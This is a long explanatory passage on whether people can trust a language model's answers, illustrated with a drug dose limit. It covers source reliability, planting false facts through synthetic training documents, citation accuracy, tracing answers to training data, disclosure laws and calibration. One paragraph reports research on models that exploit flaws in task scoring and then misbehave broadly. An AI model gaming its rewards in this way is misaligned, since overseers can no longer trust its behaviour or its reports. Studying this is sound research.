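A trace of how reliable each source had been would be more useful to him. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, looked for one by marking statements with random tags. Each statement said that a made-up name stood for some famous person. Those with one tag always agreed with the questions and answers in the training text, and those with the other always conflicted with them. The researchers then trained the model on new statements with both tags, but without any questions to show which were right. Afterwards, the model was more likely to answer questions as if a new statement were true when the statement had the previously reliable tag.

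The difference was small but statistically clear, and it grew with model size. On one test, however, the model did better with a tag it had never seen than with the reliable one, which fits poorly with the other results. Still, the experiment shows that ordinary training can make a model learn more from a source that has been right before, without anyone programming it to do so.

It is less clear that this happens with natural text. Slocum and colleagues planted falsehoods in a model using invented documents, which they rewrote to cite famous people and institutions, fictional ones, or no source at all. The choice of source made no difference to how far the model believed the falsehoods. Clear, direct statements and agreement among the documents mattered much more. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) found that attaching web addresses to training pages made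 training more efficient, and suggested that the model might be learning to favor useful sites. But labels giving only a page's topic worked about as well, so the benefit may come from grouping similar pages rather than judging their quality.

Models respond to a source's standing when the prompt identifies the source. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) gave models conflicting claims, each attributed to a named source. The models favored claims from governments and newspapers over claims from individuals and social media, but repeating the claim from the less credible source could reverse that preference.

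Warnings inside training documents can also fail. A news report, *LLMs believe false statements even after explicit warnings that they're false*, describes experiments with documents that stated falsehoods, such as that the singer Ed Sheeran had won an Olympic 100-meter race, and warned that they were false. The models came to believe the falsehoods even when the documents repeated the warning many times or were labeled as fiction or as the work of a debunked conspiracy site. Corrections that named the real winner worked better, but the models still affirmed the six false claims 39.9% of the time on average.

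In informal follow-up experiments, gabeorosan found that attributing a document to a known fiction author, or quoting a credible expert who denied the claim, reduced the model's belief more than simply stating that the document was false. The suggested reason is that such framings are more common in ordinary text. If so, whether a model learns to discount a page depends on how the page signals its unreliability. A model trained on a page that mentions 60 mg only to call it outdated might still learn the figure without the warning.

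### Facts planted on purpose

Researchers who plant a fact in a model know the fact's whole history, so they can see what the model retains of that history. In experiments by Slocum and colleagues, models usually came to believe a falsehood after training on 2,000 to 10,000 invented documents, each about 500 tokens long. Using many kinds of document had little effect on the models' answers to direct questions, but it made them much more likely to apply the falsehood in tasks that didn't mention it. A claim that appears in many kinds of training document is therefore likely to be well integrated with a model's other knowledge, even if a single author wrote them all.

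Models also hold a planted fact more firmly when they learn it through training than when the prompt states it. Prompted models used a falsehood in their work but often abandoned it when challenged. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) tested training models on documents to accept whatever facts their prompts listed. The resulting beliefs were stronger than those from prompting alone, but models abandoned them more easily under argument than beliefs from training on documents about one fact.

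Slocum and colleagues found that longer reasoning hardly reduced a model's belief in a planted falsehood. The model was designed to reason at length before answering, and they told it to question the reliability of what it knew. In one case it recalled that cake recipes commonly give 350 °F and still settled on the planted 450 °F. A patient who asks a model to double-check a dose may get the same figure with a longer argument for it.

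Researchers can sometimes learn more by examining the model's activations. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) planted five falsehoods, including one about the FDA's approval of a drug for the nerve disease ALS, and found signs of the planted subject in the activations. Training on fewer documents or mixing in unrelated text made these signs fainter, but also affected how far the model adopted the falsehood. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) lists later studies in which planting facts also damaged a model's other abilities.

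These signs are least helpful where a listener most needs them. Slocum and colleagues trained probes to separate planted falsehoods from true statements, and the probes caught most of the falsehoods. But they missed every falsehood about events after the model's original training data ended, and three of five plausible falsehoods about earlier events. A slightly wrong dose for a rare drug would be similarly plausible.

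A model can also affirm a planted claim that has little effect on what it learns next. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) studied models that learn to exploit flaws in the scoring of their training tasks, which can lead to bad behavior well beyond those tasks. They first trained models on documents that described such cheating as acceptable, hoping to break this link. The models then spoke well of cheating, but they still misbehaved broadly after learning to cheat. Jose and Stastny concluded that such documents can predictably add new associations but do not easily override old ones. Asking a model what it thinks is therefore an imperfect way to find out what its training has done.

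### Citing from memory

A model trained to link facts to documents could tell the patient where its figure came from. Models without such training have been poor at this. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cite Pretrain*, cite studies from 2023 and 2024 in which models invented 86% and up to 91.4% of the references they wrote from memory. Among the real references, models attributed claims to the wrong work in 24 to 46% of cases.

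In 2024 Khalifa and colleagues showed that training could help a model identify where it learned a fact. They used 100,000 short documents about invented people, with each fact appearing in only one document. When tested on documents it had not practiced citing, the model could often name the right one. The document that stated a fact was therefore always the one the model had learned it from. A real dose limit, however, appears on many pages, and the model need not have learned it from any single one.

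Huang and colleagues moved to real text, including Wikipedia and scientific papers. When they added each document's title to its end, a model with 7 billion weights cited the correct scientific paper only 2.4% of the time. They then wrote extra training text to teach the model to go from a title to its facts and from facts to their title. Correct citations rose to 32.6%, and on another set of documents they were still rising when the added text reached 16 times the amount of the original.

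The same study found a large gap between knowing a fact and knowing its source. GPT-4.1, a much stronger model without this special training, scored 93% for the accuracy of its answers about the scientific papers, but none of its citations were correct. Its citation task was harder, because the specially trained models could choose only from a list of real titles.

A model can also get a title right by guessing, since Wikipedia articles are usually named after their subjects. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 20% on a Wikipedia test before it had been trained to link documents to titles. To test for this, Huang and colleagues looked at questions about invented documents whose titles were hard to guess. The trained model still cited the right document about 40% of the time, so it had learned some connections between facts and documents.

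### A supplied document or stored knowledge

People often give a model a document and ask about it, and a simpler question is whether the answer came from the document at all. *Context or Knowledge* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) studies how a model produces its reply when asked this. As a model processes text, it stores numbers for each word or fragment, which it can use in later steps. These stored numbers, called the key-value cache, depend on the preceding text as well as the words themselves, so the same question can produce different numbers after different documents.

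The researchers used four models with between 7 and 32 billion weights and a pool of 155 simple facts, such as the capital of France. Each model read a one-sentence document that was true, false, about something else, or about no fact at all. The researchers told it to use a relevant document even if it seemed wrong, and otherwise to answer from its own knowledge. After reading "The capital of France is Tokyo," it answered "Tokyo" and attributed the answer to the document. After reading a sentence about snow, it answered "Paris" and attributed the answer to its own knowledge.

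The researchers then repeated the procedure, but altered the cache after the model had answered and before they asked about the source.

| Change to the cache after the answer | Reports that changed, in all four models |
|---|---|
| Remove the false document | 0% |
| Replace the false document with an irrelevant one | 0% |
| Replace an irrelevant document with a true one that states the answer | 0% |
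| Keep the document, but transplant the stored question and answer from a run with a different kind of document | 100% |
| Transplant the stored question and answer from a run with the same kind of document | 0% |

The report must depend on something the model stored while answering. Rereading the document doesn't explain the report, because replacing the document never changed it, even though the model could quote the replacement. Judging whether the answer fitted what the model already knew doesn't explain it either, because the transplant changed the report while the words of the answer stayed the same.

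In the two smaller models, the researchers found a pattern in the stored numbers that they could add or subtract to reverse 98.9 to 100% of the reports, while random changes of the same size reversed at most 1.1%. Applying the same pattern while the model was still answering switched between 51 and 85% of answers from the document to memory or the other way, against the model's instructions. The pattern is thus related to both where the answer comes from and what the model later reports about it.

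These clean percentages cover only the runs in which the model had first answered and reported as expected, which were at least 92% of runs in nearly every condition and about 81% in the worst. There were rare exceptions with paragraphs from Wikipedia. Afendulev and colleagues tested only one wording of the source question, and they don't claim that models' reports are accurate in general. They also can't tell whether the stored trace records that the model used the document or only that a relevant document was there.

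Most importantly for a source without a history, the experiment distinguishes a supplied document from stored knowledge, but not one training source from another. If a patient pastes in a leaflet and asks about the dose, the model may be able to report whether it answered from the leaflet. If it reports that it used its own knowledge, the answer could have come from the 2011 notice, the label that the notice replaced, or a stranger's forum post.

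### Tests of introspection

Other researchers have asked more generally whether models can examine and report their own internal states. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) set two conditions for introspection in a strong sense. The report must depend on internal states in a way that the input alone couldn't reveal, and the model must represent those states as its own, not just be affected by them. They then reexamined experiments that seemed to show introspection.

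One of these experiments bears directly on sources. Models read a claim that contradicted their stored knowledge, such as that the capital of France is Rome, and had to predict whether that knowledge or the claim would have more influence inside them. They did moderately well, but Singh and colleagues found that a simple classifier did as well or better when given only numerical representations of two of the names involved, such as "France" and "Rome." On one measure the classifier scored 57% and the model 48%. The model could have been guessing from the names in the same way, without examining itself.

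In an earlier experiment, models detected that researchers were altering their activations. Singh and colleagues added cases in which an odd prompt, rather than a change to the activations, pushed the model toward a concept. Four models often reported tampering in these cases too, even when instructed to tell the two kinds of case apart. They seem to have detected that something was unusual without identifying what it was.

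The transplants in *Context or Knowledge* avoid part of this criticism. The report changed while the model's words and document stayed the same, so it must have depended on the internal state. But in an ordinary conversation, anyone who could read the document could usually make the same report as the model. For facts from training, an observer would have no document to read, and neither study shows that a model could do better than that observer.

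### Citations that come after the answer

Many systems now search for documents to cite. Huang and colleagues explain that some search first and give the model what they find, while others take a finished answer and look for documents that match it. In the second kind, a cited document can support the answer without having contributed to it. This can also happen in the first kind, because a model may answer from memory and then cite a page that agrees. Jonas Wallat and colleagues called this post-rationalization in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024), and reported that up to 57% of the citations in their experiments did not reflect real reliance on the cited document.

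Suppose a model learned the 40 mg limit from forum posts but cites the FDA's notice. For this figure, the patient is no worse off, since he can read the notice and rely on that. But he learns little from the citation about where the model gets its doses in general, so it gives him no reason to trust the next answer that lacks one. And if the FDA withdrew the notice, the model could go on recalling 40 mg, because its figure never depended on the notice.

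Suppose the model recalls the old limit of 60 mg. Software that searches for pages matching the answer may well find a copy of the old label, which does state that figure, but the patient is still misinformed. Searching for agreement is a poor test of an answer because outdated and mistaken claims often have documents that support them too. Finding out which documents actually shaped the answer requires tracing it from outside the model.

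### Inherited and live correction

A model that gives 40 mg as the limit benefits from the 2011 correction, even if it has no record that the correction happened. Brett Reynolds, in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, calls this derivative answerability, meaning that past checks on the facts constrain what the model produces, provided their effects survive training. Once training is over, new facts can't change the weights. If the FDA changed the limit tomorrow, the model on its own would still give 40 mg.

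Live answerability requires some way for a new discrepancy to affect the current answer. Reynolds therefore assesses the model together with whatever records, tools and reviewers are available for the task. The sentence "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead" means the same whether it comes from a calibrated instrument or from a model that has learned what such reports look like, but only the instrument's reading would have changed if the sample had contained more lead.

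An arrangement needs more than a live route to have what Reynolds calls corrective control. Evidence has to reach the arrangement, and the check has to be sufficiently independent of the answer it is checking. The arrangement must also be able to identify what went wrong and revise the answer in a way that improves it. Reynolds predicts that each kind of route will help mainly with the tasks it serves. Asking a model the same question several times should expose inconsistency, while looking things up should help where the model lacks a record. These predictions still need to be tested.

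*To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) notes that knowledge in a model's weights is expensive to update and hard to trace, whereas a separate collection of documents can change without retraining the model. But an updated document helps only if the search can change the answer. A system that checks the current label before answering can pick up a new limit, if the model follows what it finds, but one that searches only for pages that agree with the answer the model has already given cannot.

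The retired pharmacist also needs a live route, which a colleague can provide by phoning her about the new limit, and she may remember it for years. A patient can also tell a model about the new limit, and the model may use it for the rest of the conversation. But the model will give the next patient the old limit unless the developer retrains it or the system saves what the first patient said.

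## Tracing a model's answer to its training documents

A model can't reliably report which documents it learned citalopram's 40 mg limit from, but someone who has its training text can look for them. Researchers call this training data attribution. They look for documents that support or influence an answer. A document supports an answer if it states or implies that answer, and influences it if training on the document changed the probability that the model would give it. The FDA's 2011 notice could do both, but a document can also do only one.

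Researchers use two main kinds of method to trace an answer to its training documents. Text search looks for documents that match the words of the answer. Influence methods estimate how the answer would have changed if a document had been missing from the training text.

### Searching the training text

In 2025 the Allen Institute for AI released a search tool for its OLMo models, whose training text it publishes. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, explain how it searches everything that a model trained on. For one of these models, that means 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The tool takes a finished answer and goes through five steps:

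1. It finds every stretch of the answer that appears word for word in the training text, keeping only the longest version of each. A stretch can't run past the end of a sentence or begin or end in the middle of a word.
2. It multiplies together the frequencies of the tokens in each stretch and keeps the stretches with the lowest products, which tend to be long or to contain rare words. From an answer of 458 tokens, it keeps at most 23 stretches.
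3. It retrieves up to ten excerpts that contain each stretch, choosing at random if there are more.
4. It merges stretches that overlap and excerpts that come from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents by the words they share with the question and answer, giving rare words more weight. This standard scoring method is called BM25.

The tool is fast because its index sorts every position in the training text alphabetically by the words that follow it, so software can look up a phrase as a reader would look up a word in a dictionary. Tracing took an average of 4.46 seconds for answers averaging 458 tokens, on a machine with 64 virtual processors and 40 terabytes of disk space.

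In one example, a model wrote that the Space Needle dated from the 1962 World's Fair. The tool highlighted the phrase and listed training documents that contained it. A user could follow a link to the original web page and judge whether to believe it.

Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat a matching document as a cause of the answer or as evidence for it. The model may have learned a dose from other pages that phrase it differently, and would then have given the same answer without the matching page. A match also doesn't show that the dose is right, since outdated figures have matching pages too.

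A document may contain the words of an answer without answering the question. *NanoKnow* searched about 97 million web documents for the answers to 3,610 questions that people had typed into Google. It found the words of the answer for 73.9% of the questions, but when a language model read the surrounding text, it confirmed that a document answered the question for only 66.2%. For a question about who had won a college basketball championship, the answer was South Carolina, and one document mentioned South Carolina only because another team had lost to it. Such coincidences are probably more common for an answer like "40 mg", which appears on pages about many drugs.

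Word-for-word search also misses sources that the model has reworded. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for computer code, where a model may copy a program but rename its variables. The system first finds the 100 most similar pieces of code by comparing numerical summaries, then ranks them by the fragments they share with the model's output. Gurioli and colleagues point out that similarity doesn't prove that the model memorized anything. Code that merely does the same job as existing programs may be a generalization from many of them, in which case it has no single source.

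Even so, supporting documents matter as a group. In *NanoKnow*, a model with 1.9 billion weights correctly answered 19.6% of the Google questions for which the search had found a supporting document, and 0.8% of the others. Some of the others may have been harder for different reasons. But accuracy was also more than twice as high on questions with more than 50 supporting documents as on those with one to five. A model's knowledge of a fact therefore seems to depend on documents that state it, though a text search can't identify which of them made a difference.

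### The influence function

The most direct way to measure a document's influence would be to retrain the model without it and compare the answers. Training a large model even once is very expensive, so researchers estimate the document's effect from the model they already have. Most use some version of the influence function, which Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang applied to modern machine learning in 2017.

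Let $q$ be a question together with its answer, and let $L(q)$ be the loss on the answer, meaning minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives it. A lower loss means a more probable answer. Let $L(d)$ be the average loss over the tokens of a training document $d$. Training looks for the weights $\theta$ that minimize the average loss over all $n$ documents. If document $d$ counted slightly more in that average, by an amount $\varepsilon$, the best weights would move by about

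$$\Delta\theta \approx -\varepsilon\, H^{-1}\,\nabla L(d).$$

The loss on the answer would then change by about $\nabla L(q)^{\mathsf T}\Delta\theta$. Leaving out the factor $-\varepsilon$ gives the influence of the document on the answer:

$$\tau(d,q) = \nabla L(q)^{\mathsf T}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla L(d).$$

A positive value means that the document makes the answer more probable. Some researchers put a minus sign in front and so count the change in the loss instead of the reduction. The formula has three factors:

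- **$\nabla L(d)$**, the document's gradient, is the direction in which moving the weights raises the loss on the document fastest. Training on the document moves the weights roughly the opposite way.
- **$\nabla L(q)$** is the corresponding direction for the answer. If it is similar to the document's, any step that makes the document more probable also makes the answer more probable.
- **$H^{-1}$** is the inverse of the Hessian, a matrix that records how steeply the loss on the whole training text curves in each direction. A change that would spoil the model's predictions of many other documents counts for less.

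A model with only two weights shows how these factors work together. Suppose the first weight affects how readily the model writes "40 mg" after the name of any drug, and the second links citalopram to its own limit. Predictions about many drugs depend on the first weight, so the loss curves four times as steeply in that direction:

$$\nabla L(q) = \begin{pmatrix}2\\1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad H = \begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad H^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix}\tfrac14&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

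| Document | Gradient | Score without $H^{-1}$ | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A page giving 40 mg as citalopram's limit | (1, 2) | 4 | 2.5 |
| A price list of other drugs sold as 40 mg tablets | (4, 0) | 8 | 2 |
| An old label giving 60 mg as citalopram's limit | (0, −1) | −1 | −1 |

The influence of the page about citalopram is $2 \times \tfrac14 \times 1 + 1 \times 1 \times 2 = 2.5$. The page ranks first, but the price list would if the calculation left out the Hessian. Even with the Hessian, the price list has 80% as much influence as the page, although it never mentions citalopram. The old label has a negative score because it made the answer less likely.

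Removing one of $n$ documents raises the loss on the answer by about $\tau/n$. If the model had trained on 100 documents, removing the page would raise the loss by 0.025, which would lower an answer's probability from 90% to about 87.8%. If it had trained on 100 million, nobody could detect the difference. A figure that appears on thousands of pages may therefore depend on all of them together without depending noticeably on any single page.

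The formula is also an approximation. It assumes that training has reached the lowest possible loss and that removing a document changes the weights very little. Researchers also have to simplify the Hessian, because for a model with 8 billion weights it would have 64 billion billion entries.

### Influence without support

In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024), Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues tested whether the most influential documents are also the ones that state the fact. They trained a model with 8 billion weights on 160 billion tokens of web text, divided into 365 million passages. They then searched all the passages for the sources of each of 5,415 facts, such as the country where Carleton College is located.

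Their influence method, TrackStar, compresses each passage's gradient to about 65,000 numbers and applies a simplified correction for the Hessian. It also scales every gradient to the same length, because a long passage can have a large gradient without being relevant. In the two-weight example, a price list ten times as influential would score 20, well above the page about citalopram. After scaling, the page scores 0.86 and the price list 0.71, however large the list's gradient is.

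Chang and colleagues compared TrackStar with BM25, the word-matching method that OLMoTrace uses for ranking. To measure support, they had another model judge whether each passage stated or implied the fact. They scored each fact as 1 divided by the rank of the first passage that did, then averaged the scores. This average, the mean reciprocal rank, is 1 if the first supporting passage always ranks first and 0.5 if it always ranks second. To measure influence, they gave the finished model one more training step on a passage and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer rose.

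| Method | Mean reciprocal rank | Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten | Average rise in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.687 | 84.5% | 0.83% |
| TrackStar | 0.338 | 51.5% | 2.11% |

So word search was much better at finding passages that stated the fact, but the passages TrackStar found had much more effect on the model's answer. In a smaller test, Chang and colleagues used Wikipedia sentences that a dataset had already labeled as stating each fact. These raised the answer's probability by only 0.52%, compared with 0.90% for the sentences TrackStar chose.

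Many of the influential passages that didn't state the fact had something in common with it. The top passage for Alemayehu Shumye's death in Addis Ababa was about a different Alemayehu, a professor in California. It could have strengthened a general association between Ethiopian names and Ethiopian places. The top passage for the home country of the Munich Symphony Orchestra listed a recording by an orchestra from Amsterdam. Other passages supported a guess, such as one saying that a Dutch writer was born in Amsterdam, which makes Dutch a likely native language. A few had no apparent connection to the fact, such as a podcast advertisement that was the top passage for the city where Cadillac was founded.

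Chang and colleagues also traced the model's wrong answers. For 28.5% of these, TrackStar found a passage that supported the model's answer, often because the question had more than one right answer. For example, the model called Ricky Gervais an actor when the dataset expected "comedian." But a much larger share of the passages only partly matched the question, which suggests that the model often guessed from names and common associations. If a model's answer about a rare drug depended mainly on pages about other drugs, that would be a reason to doubt it.

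However, this measure of influence shows how one more training step on a passage would change the finished model, which may differ from how the passage changed the model during training. If the model learned a fact thoroughly from a page early on, another training step on that page would change little, so the page could score low even if it was an important cause. Chang and colleagues suggest that this may explain why supporting passages were less prominent for the most common facts. They also found that influence and support aligned more closely as models grew and trained on more text, so the gap may be smaller in today's much larger models.

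### Facts with a known source

When a model is trained on real web text, nobody knows for certain which documents it learned a fact from. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, avoided this problem by inventing the facts. They further trained a 4-billion-weight model on documents about made-up functions that always return the same value, or made-up rules such as which queue a stalled vehicle should join. The model could have learned these only from the documents that stated them, so a good influence method should rank those documents first.

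Yu and colleagues then changed one feature of the training text at a time. When each made-up function appeared in one document, the influence method TRAK found the right document about 90% of the time. When each function appeared in 50 differently worded documents, TRAK's 50 highest-ranked results included fewer than 10% of them. Another method, EK-FAC, fell from 70% to 45%. TRAK's success fell almost to zero when they added documents that copied the form of the test question but described an irrelevant function. BM25 did well throughout, largely because the made-up functions had distinctive names that a word search could find.

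This makes a dose limit harder to trace, because the limit appears on many pages in different words, and many other pages give limits for other drugs in the same form.

Yu and colleagues found the cause by scoring each token separately. Only a few tokens in a document state the fact, and averaging over the whole document dilutes their scores. Suppose ten tokens on a 200-token page state the dose and score 1 each, while the rest score 0. The page averages 0.05, so it would rank below an irrelevant page on which every token scores 0.06.

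The usual loss makes this worse. If $p$ is the probability that the model gives to a token, then

$$\nabla(-\log p) = (1-p)\,\nabla\!\left(-\log\frac{p}{1-p}\right).$$

The factor $1-p$ is 0.5 for a token the model predicts with 50% probability and 0.01 for one it predicts with 99% probability. When a model has learned a fact well, it predicts the key tokens with high probability, so their gradients are close to zero. The standard calculation therefore tends to hide the evidence for the facts the model has learned best.

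Yu and colleagues fixed both problems by using the loss on the right-hand side, which lacks this factor, and by counting only each document's highest-scoring tokens. In one test with 50 documents per fact and irrelevant lookalikes, a simple influence method found 1% of the right documents. Counting only the top ten tokens raised this to 30%, changing the loss alone raised it to 35%, and the two changes together raised it to 100%. Averaged over all their tests, the two changes together improved six methods by 35 to 72 percentage points. TrackStar gained the least, but its 35-point gain suggests that part of the gap between influence and support in the earlier experiment came from the method rather than from how models learn.

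They also ran something close to the direct test on a separate collection of real facts. They removed the highest-ranked documents, retrained the model and measured how far its accuracy fell. When they removed the most documents, the new loss increased the fall from 8% to 40% for TRAK, and both changes together increased it from 30% to 46% for EK-FAC. The repaired methods were therefore better at finding documents that the model's answers depended on.

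These results may not carry over to a patient's question. The tests covered only single-token answers, and the model learned the invented facts in a short extra round of training on one kind of task. The best number of tokens to count also varied between tasks, and there is no obvious way to choose it for a real answer, because nobody knows in advance which documents are right.

### Pages on the same topic

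A page can discuss citalopram at length and mention doses without giving the dose limit. In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) tested whether tracing methods can distinguish such pages from those that contain the answer. They wrote 3,537 encyclopedia articles about invented people, places and things, and trained nine models on them. For each article they also made "anti-documents," which kept the topic, the names and much of the wording but deleted or altered the facts needed to answer the test questions.

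Li and colleagues asked the models about the articles and had each method list the ten documents most likely to support the reply. On direct questions, the best existing search methods included a true source in the list 55.7% of the time. They then trained a scoring program on replies whose sources they knew, using the anti-documents as examples of what not to choose. The program used the reply's text and the model's internal activations, and its list included a true source 77.2% of the time.

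Averaged over five ways of asking, the search methods succeeded 37.3% of the time and the trained program 52.2%. When the questions were indirect and shared few words with the source, the search methods succeeded only 12.0% of the time and the trained program 17.7%. A patient who describes his prescription and asks whether it is safe is asking this kind of indirect question about the dose limit.

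The trained program also depends on examples with known sources, which exist here because the researchers invented the articles. For facts a model learned from ordinary web pages, someone would first have to find the sources by other means. Li and colleagues add that a high rank is evidence that a document supports a reply, but doesn't prove the document caused the reply.

### Who can trace an answer

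Text search needs the training text and an index of it. Influence methods also need the model's weights, to calculate the gradients, and a lot of computing power and storage. TrackStar's index of 365 million passages took up 87 terabytes. A similar index with one entry for each of OLMo's 3.2 billion training documents would need about 750 terabytes.

| Who wants to trace an answer | Training text | Weights | What is possible |
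|---|---|---|---|
| The model's developer | Yes | Yes | Text search and influence methods |
| A user of a fully open model, such as OLMo | Yes | Yes | Text search, and influence methods with enough computing power |
| A user of a model with published weights only | Usually no | Yes | Scoring a suspected document, without knowing whether the model trained on it |
| A user of a closed model | No | No | Neither |

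Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, looked for ways to trace a model's answers without access to its weights. An outsider can train a substitute model on the same data and calculate influence from that. This worked fairly well when the substitute had the same general design as the original, even at a different size, but failed when the designs differed. An untrained substitute also gave somewhat informative scores, which could save outsiders much of the computation.

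All of this requires the training text, and Zhang and colleagues assumed that the outsider has it. They justified this partly by pointing to new disclosure laws, including the European Union's AI Act.

### What disclosure laws require

The AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model on the EU market to publish a summary of the model's training content. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this duty has applied to new models since August 2, 2025, and providers of older models have until August 2, 2027. Enforcement began on August 2, 2026, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reported. Providers that don't comply can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

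The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) requires model providers to list their main datasets, describe their other sources, and name the top 10% of the internet domains they collected text from, ranked by the amount of content. Smaller companies can name fewer domains. Providers must also give the period in which they collected the text, but they report the amount of data only as one of three very broad ranges. They don't have to identify particular documents or reveal the exact mix of sources, and the EU's AI Office will not check whether a model was trained on a particular work.

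In practice, the summaries have contained even less. The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin reported in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) that no provider had named the specific websites it collected text from. Most said they used Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, but didn't say which version, so outsiders couldn't work out which pages it included. In late August the AI Office sent formal requests to more than 30 companies that had published no detailed summary, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

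California has had a similar law, AB 2013, since January 1, 2026. The law, as published on FindLaw, requires developers to post a "high-level summary of the datasets" they used, covering twelve items. These include the datasets' sources or owners, their approximate size, whether they contain copyrighted or personal information, and when the developer collected the data, but none of the items concerns individual documents.

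The AI company xAI has sued to block the law. A federal judge refused in March 2026 to suspend it while the case proceeds, as Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reported. The appeals judges who heard the case on November 18 seemed skeptical of xAI's arguments, according to Atkins's *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (2026). They had not published a decision by November 28.

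Neither law would let a patient trace a single answer to its source. Even a complete EU summary that listed the FDA's website wouldn't show whether the model had trained on the 2011 notice, let alone whether the model's figure depended on that notice. The EU summaries are mainly meant to help people such as copyright holders exercise their rights without exposing companies' trade secrets.

The summaries can still give a listener some general history. If a summary states when the developer stopped collecting text, a patient knows to check whether the limit has changed since then. The date has to be clear for this to work, and the AI Accountability Lab complained about wording such as "some data was collected up to" a given date. Two summaries that list the same datasets also give reason to doubt that the models' answers are independent.

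### What a trace gives a listener

Suppose a developer uses a text search to trace the model's answer of 40 mg, finds the FDA's notice supporting it, and shows the notice to the patient. The patient can read it and judge the figure for himself, but an ordinary web search could have given him the same notice, and possibly a later revision that the training text lacks.

If an influence method instead finds price lists for other drugs sold as 40 mg tablets, he has found a likely cause of the model's answer but no support for it. The figure may still be right, but the trace suggests that the model might have given it for many other drugs too. One odd result proves little, because influence methods sometimes return irrelevant pages. If nearly all the influential pages were about other drugs, he would have good reason to look up the limit.

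A document that both supports a model's answer and influenced it is the closest thing to a reply to "How do you know?" If the FDA's notice did both, the patient knows nearly as much about where the figure came from as if a pharmacist had named the notice as her source. But such a document can also be a bad source, since the old label could state the 60 mg limit and have caused a model to repeat it.

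A model's answer that gives a well-known figure probably depends on thousands of pages, so a list of the ten most influential may not be very informative. It would be more useful to know what share of the influence came from official labels, medical textbooks and forum posts, and how many of those pages copied the figure from one another. The tracing methods described here identify influential pages, but they don't establish who copied whom. If one of those pages is a forum post, someone still has to find out where its author got the figure.

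## Calibration as grounds for trust

A patient usually can't find out which pages gave a model its figure for a dose, but he can ask how sure it is. The reply is useful if the model is calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. The statistician Philip Dawid explained the idea in 1982 with a weather forecaster. For every probability that she uses, it should rain on that fraction of the days to which she assigned it. In symbols, if $C$ is the confidence a source states and $Z$ is 1 when its claim is true and 0 when it is false, the source is calibrated if

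$$P(Z = 1 \mid C = x) = x$$

for every $x$ it uses. Of 1,000 claims that it makes at 80%, about 800 should be true.

Researchers often summarize miscalibration in one number, the expected calibration error. They group claims by stated confidence, find the gap between the average confidence and the share of true claims in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. Suppose a model makes 500 claims with 90% confidence, of which 80% are true, and 500 with 60% confidence, of which 60% are true. The gaps are 10 points and zero, so its expected calibration error is 5 points.

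### Adopting a source's confidence

Philosophers call it deference when a listener takes over a source's probability as his own. Gallow, in *Local and Global Deference*, states the principle for a single claim. In the terms used here, it is

$$P(\text{claim} \mid \text{source says } x) = x,$$

where $P$ is the listener's own degree of confidence. David Lewis proposed in 1980 that people should defer in this way to objective chances. Someone who knows only that a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads should be 50% confident that it will.

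The patient can apply the principle without knowing any of the source's evidence. Suppose a model gave 1,000 answers about doses at 90% confidence, and he has good reason to think that 900 of them were correct. If he can't distinguish the answer in front of him from the others, he should be 90% confident in it. Some of the answers may have come from official labels and others from forum posts, but the number of correct answers already reflects any effect this had on accuracy.

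A patient can rely on a model's overall calibration to judge a particular answer only if he can't distinguish that answer from the rest, because calibration, like any other measure of reliability, depends on which answers are counted. Suppose the answers that a model gave at 90% confidence were right 95% of the time for common drugs but only 70% of the time for rare ones. The model could still be calibrated over the whole set, but a patient asking about a rare drug should be only 70% confident in its answer.

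### When the listener knows more

Deference also fails if the listener has relevant information that the source lacks. Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, imagines having secretly seeded the clouds to make it rain. The local forecaster, who doesn't know this, puts the chance of rain at 5%. It would be silly to adopt her figure, but also wasteful to ignore it. Elga's answer is to adopt the probability she would give if she knew about the seeding:

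$$P(H \mid \text{advisor has } P') = P'(H \mid X),$$

where $H$ is the claim, $P'$ is the advisor's set of probabilities, and $X$ is the listener's extra information.

In this case the listener trusts the forecaster's judgment but not her information. Hall (2004), in *Two mistakes about credence and chance*, distinguished experts who deserve deference because they have more information from those who deserve it because they are better at judging what given information supports. A person can have one advantage without the other, as in Elga's example of a forecaster who has plenty of weather data but is too drunk to interpret it. The retired pharmacist may have the opposite problem, since her judgment about drugs could be as good as ever while her information is years out of date.

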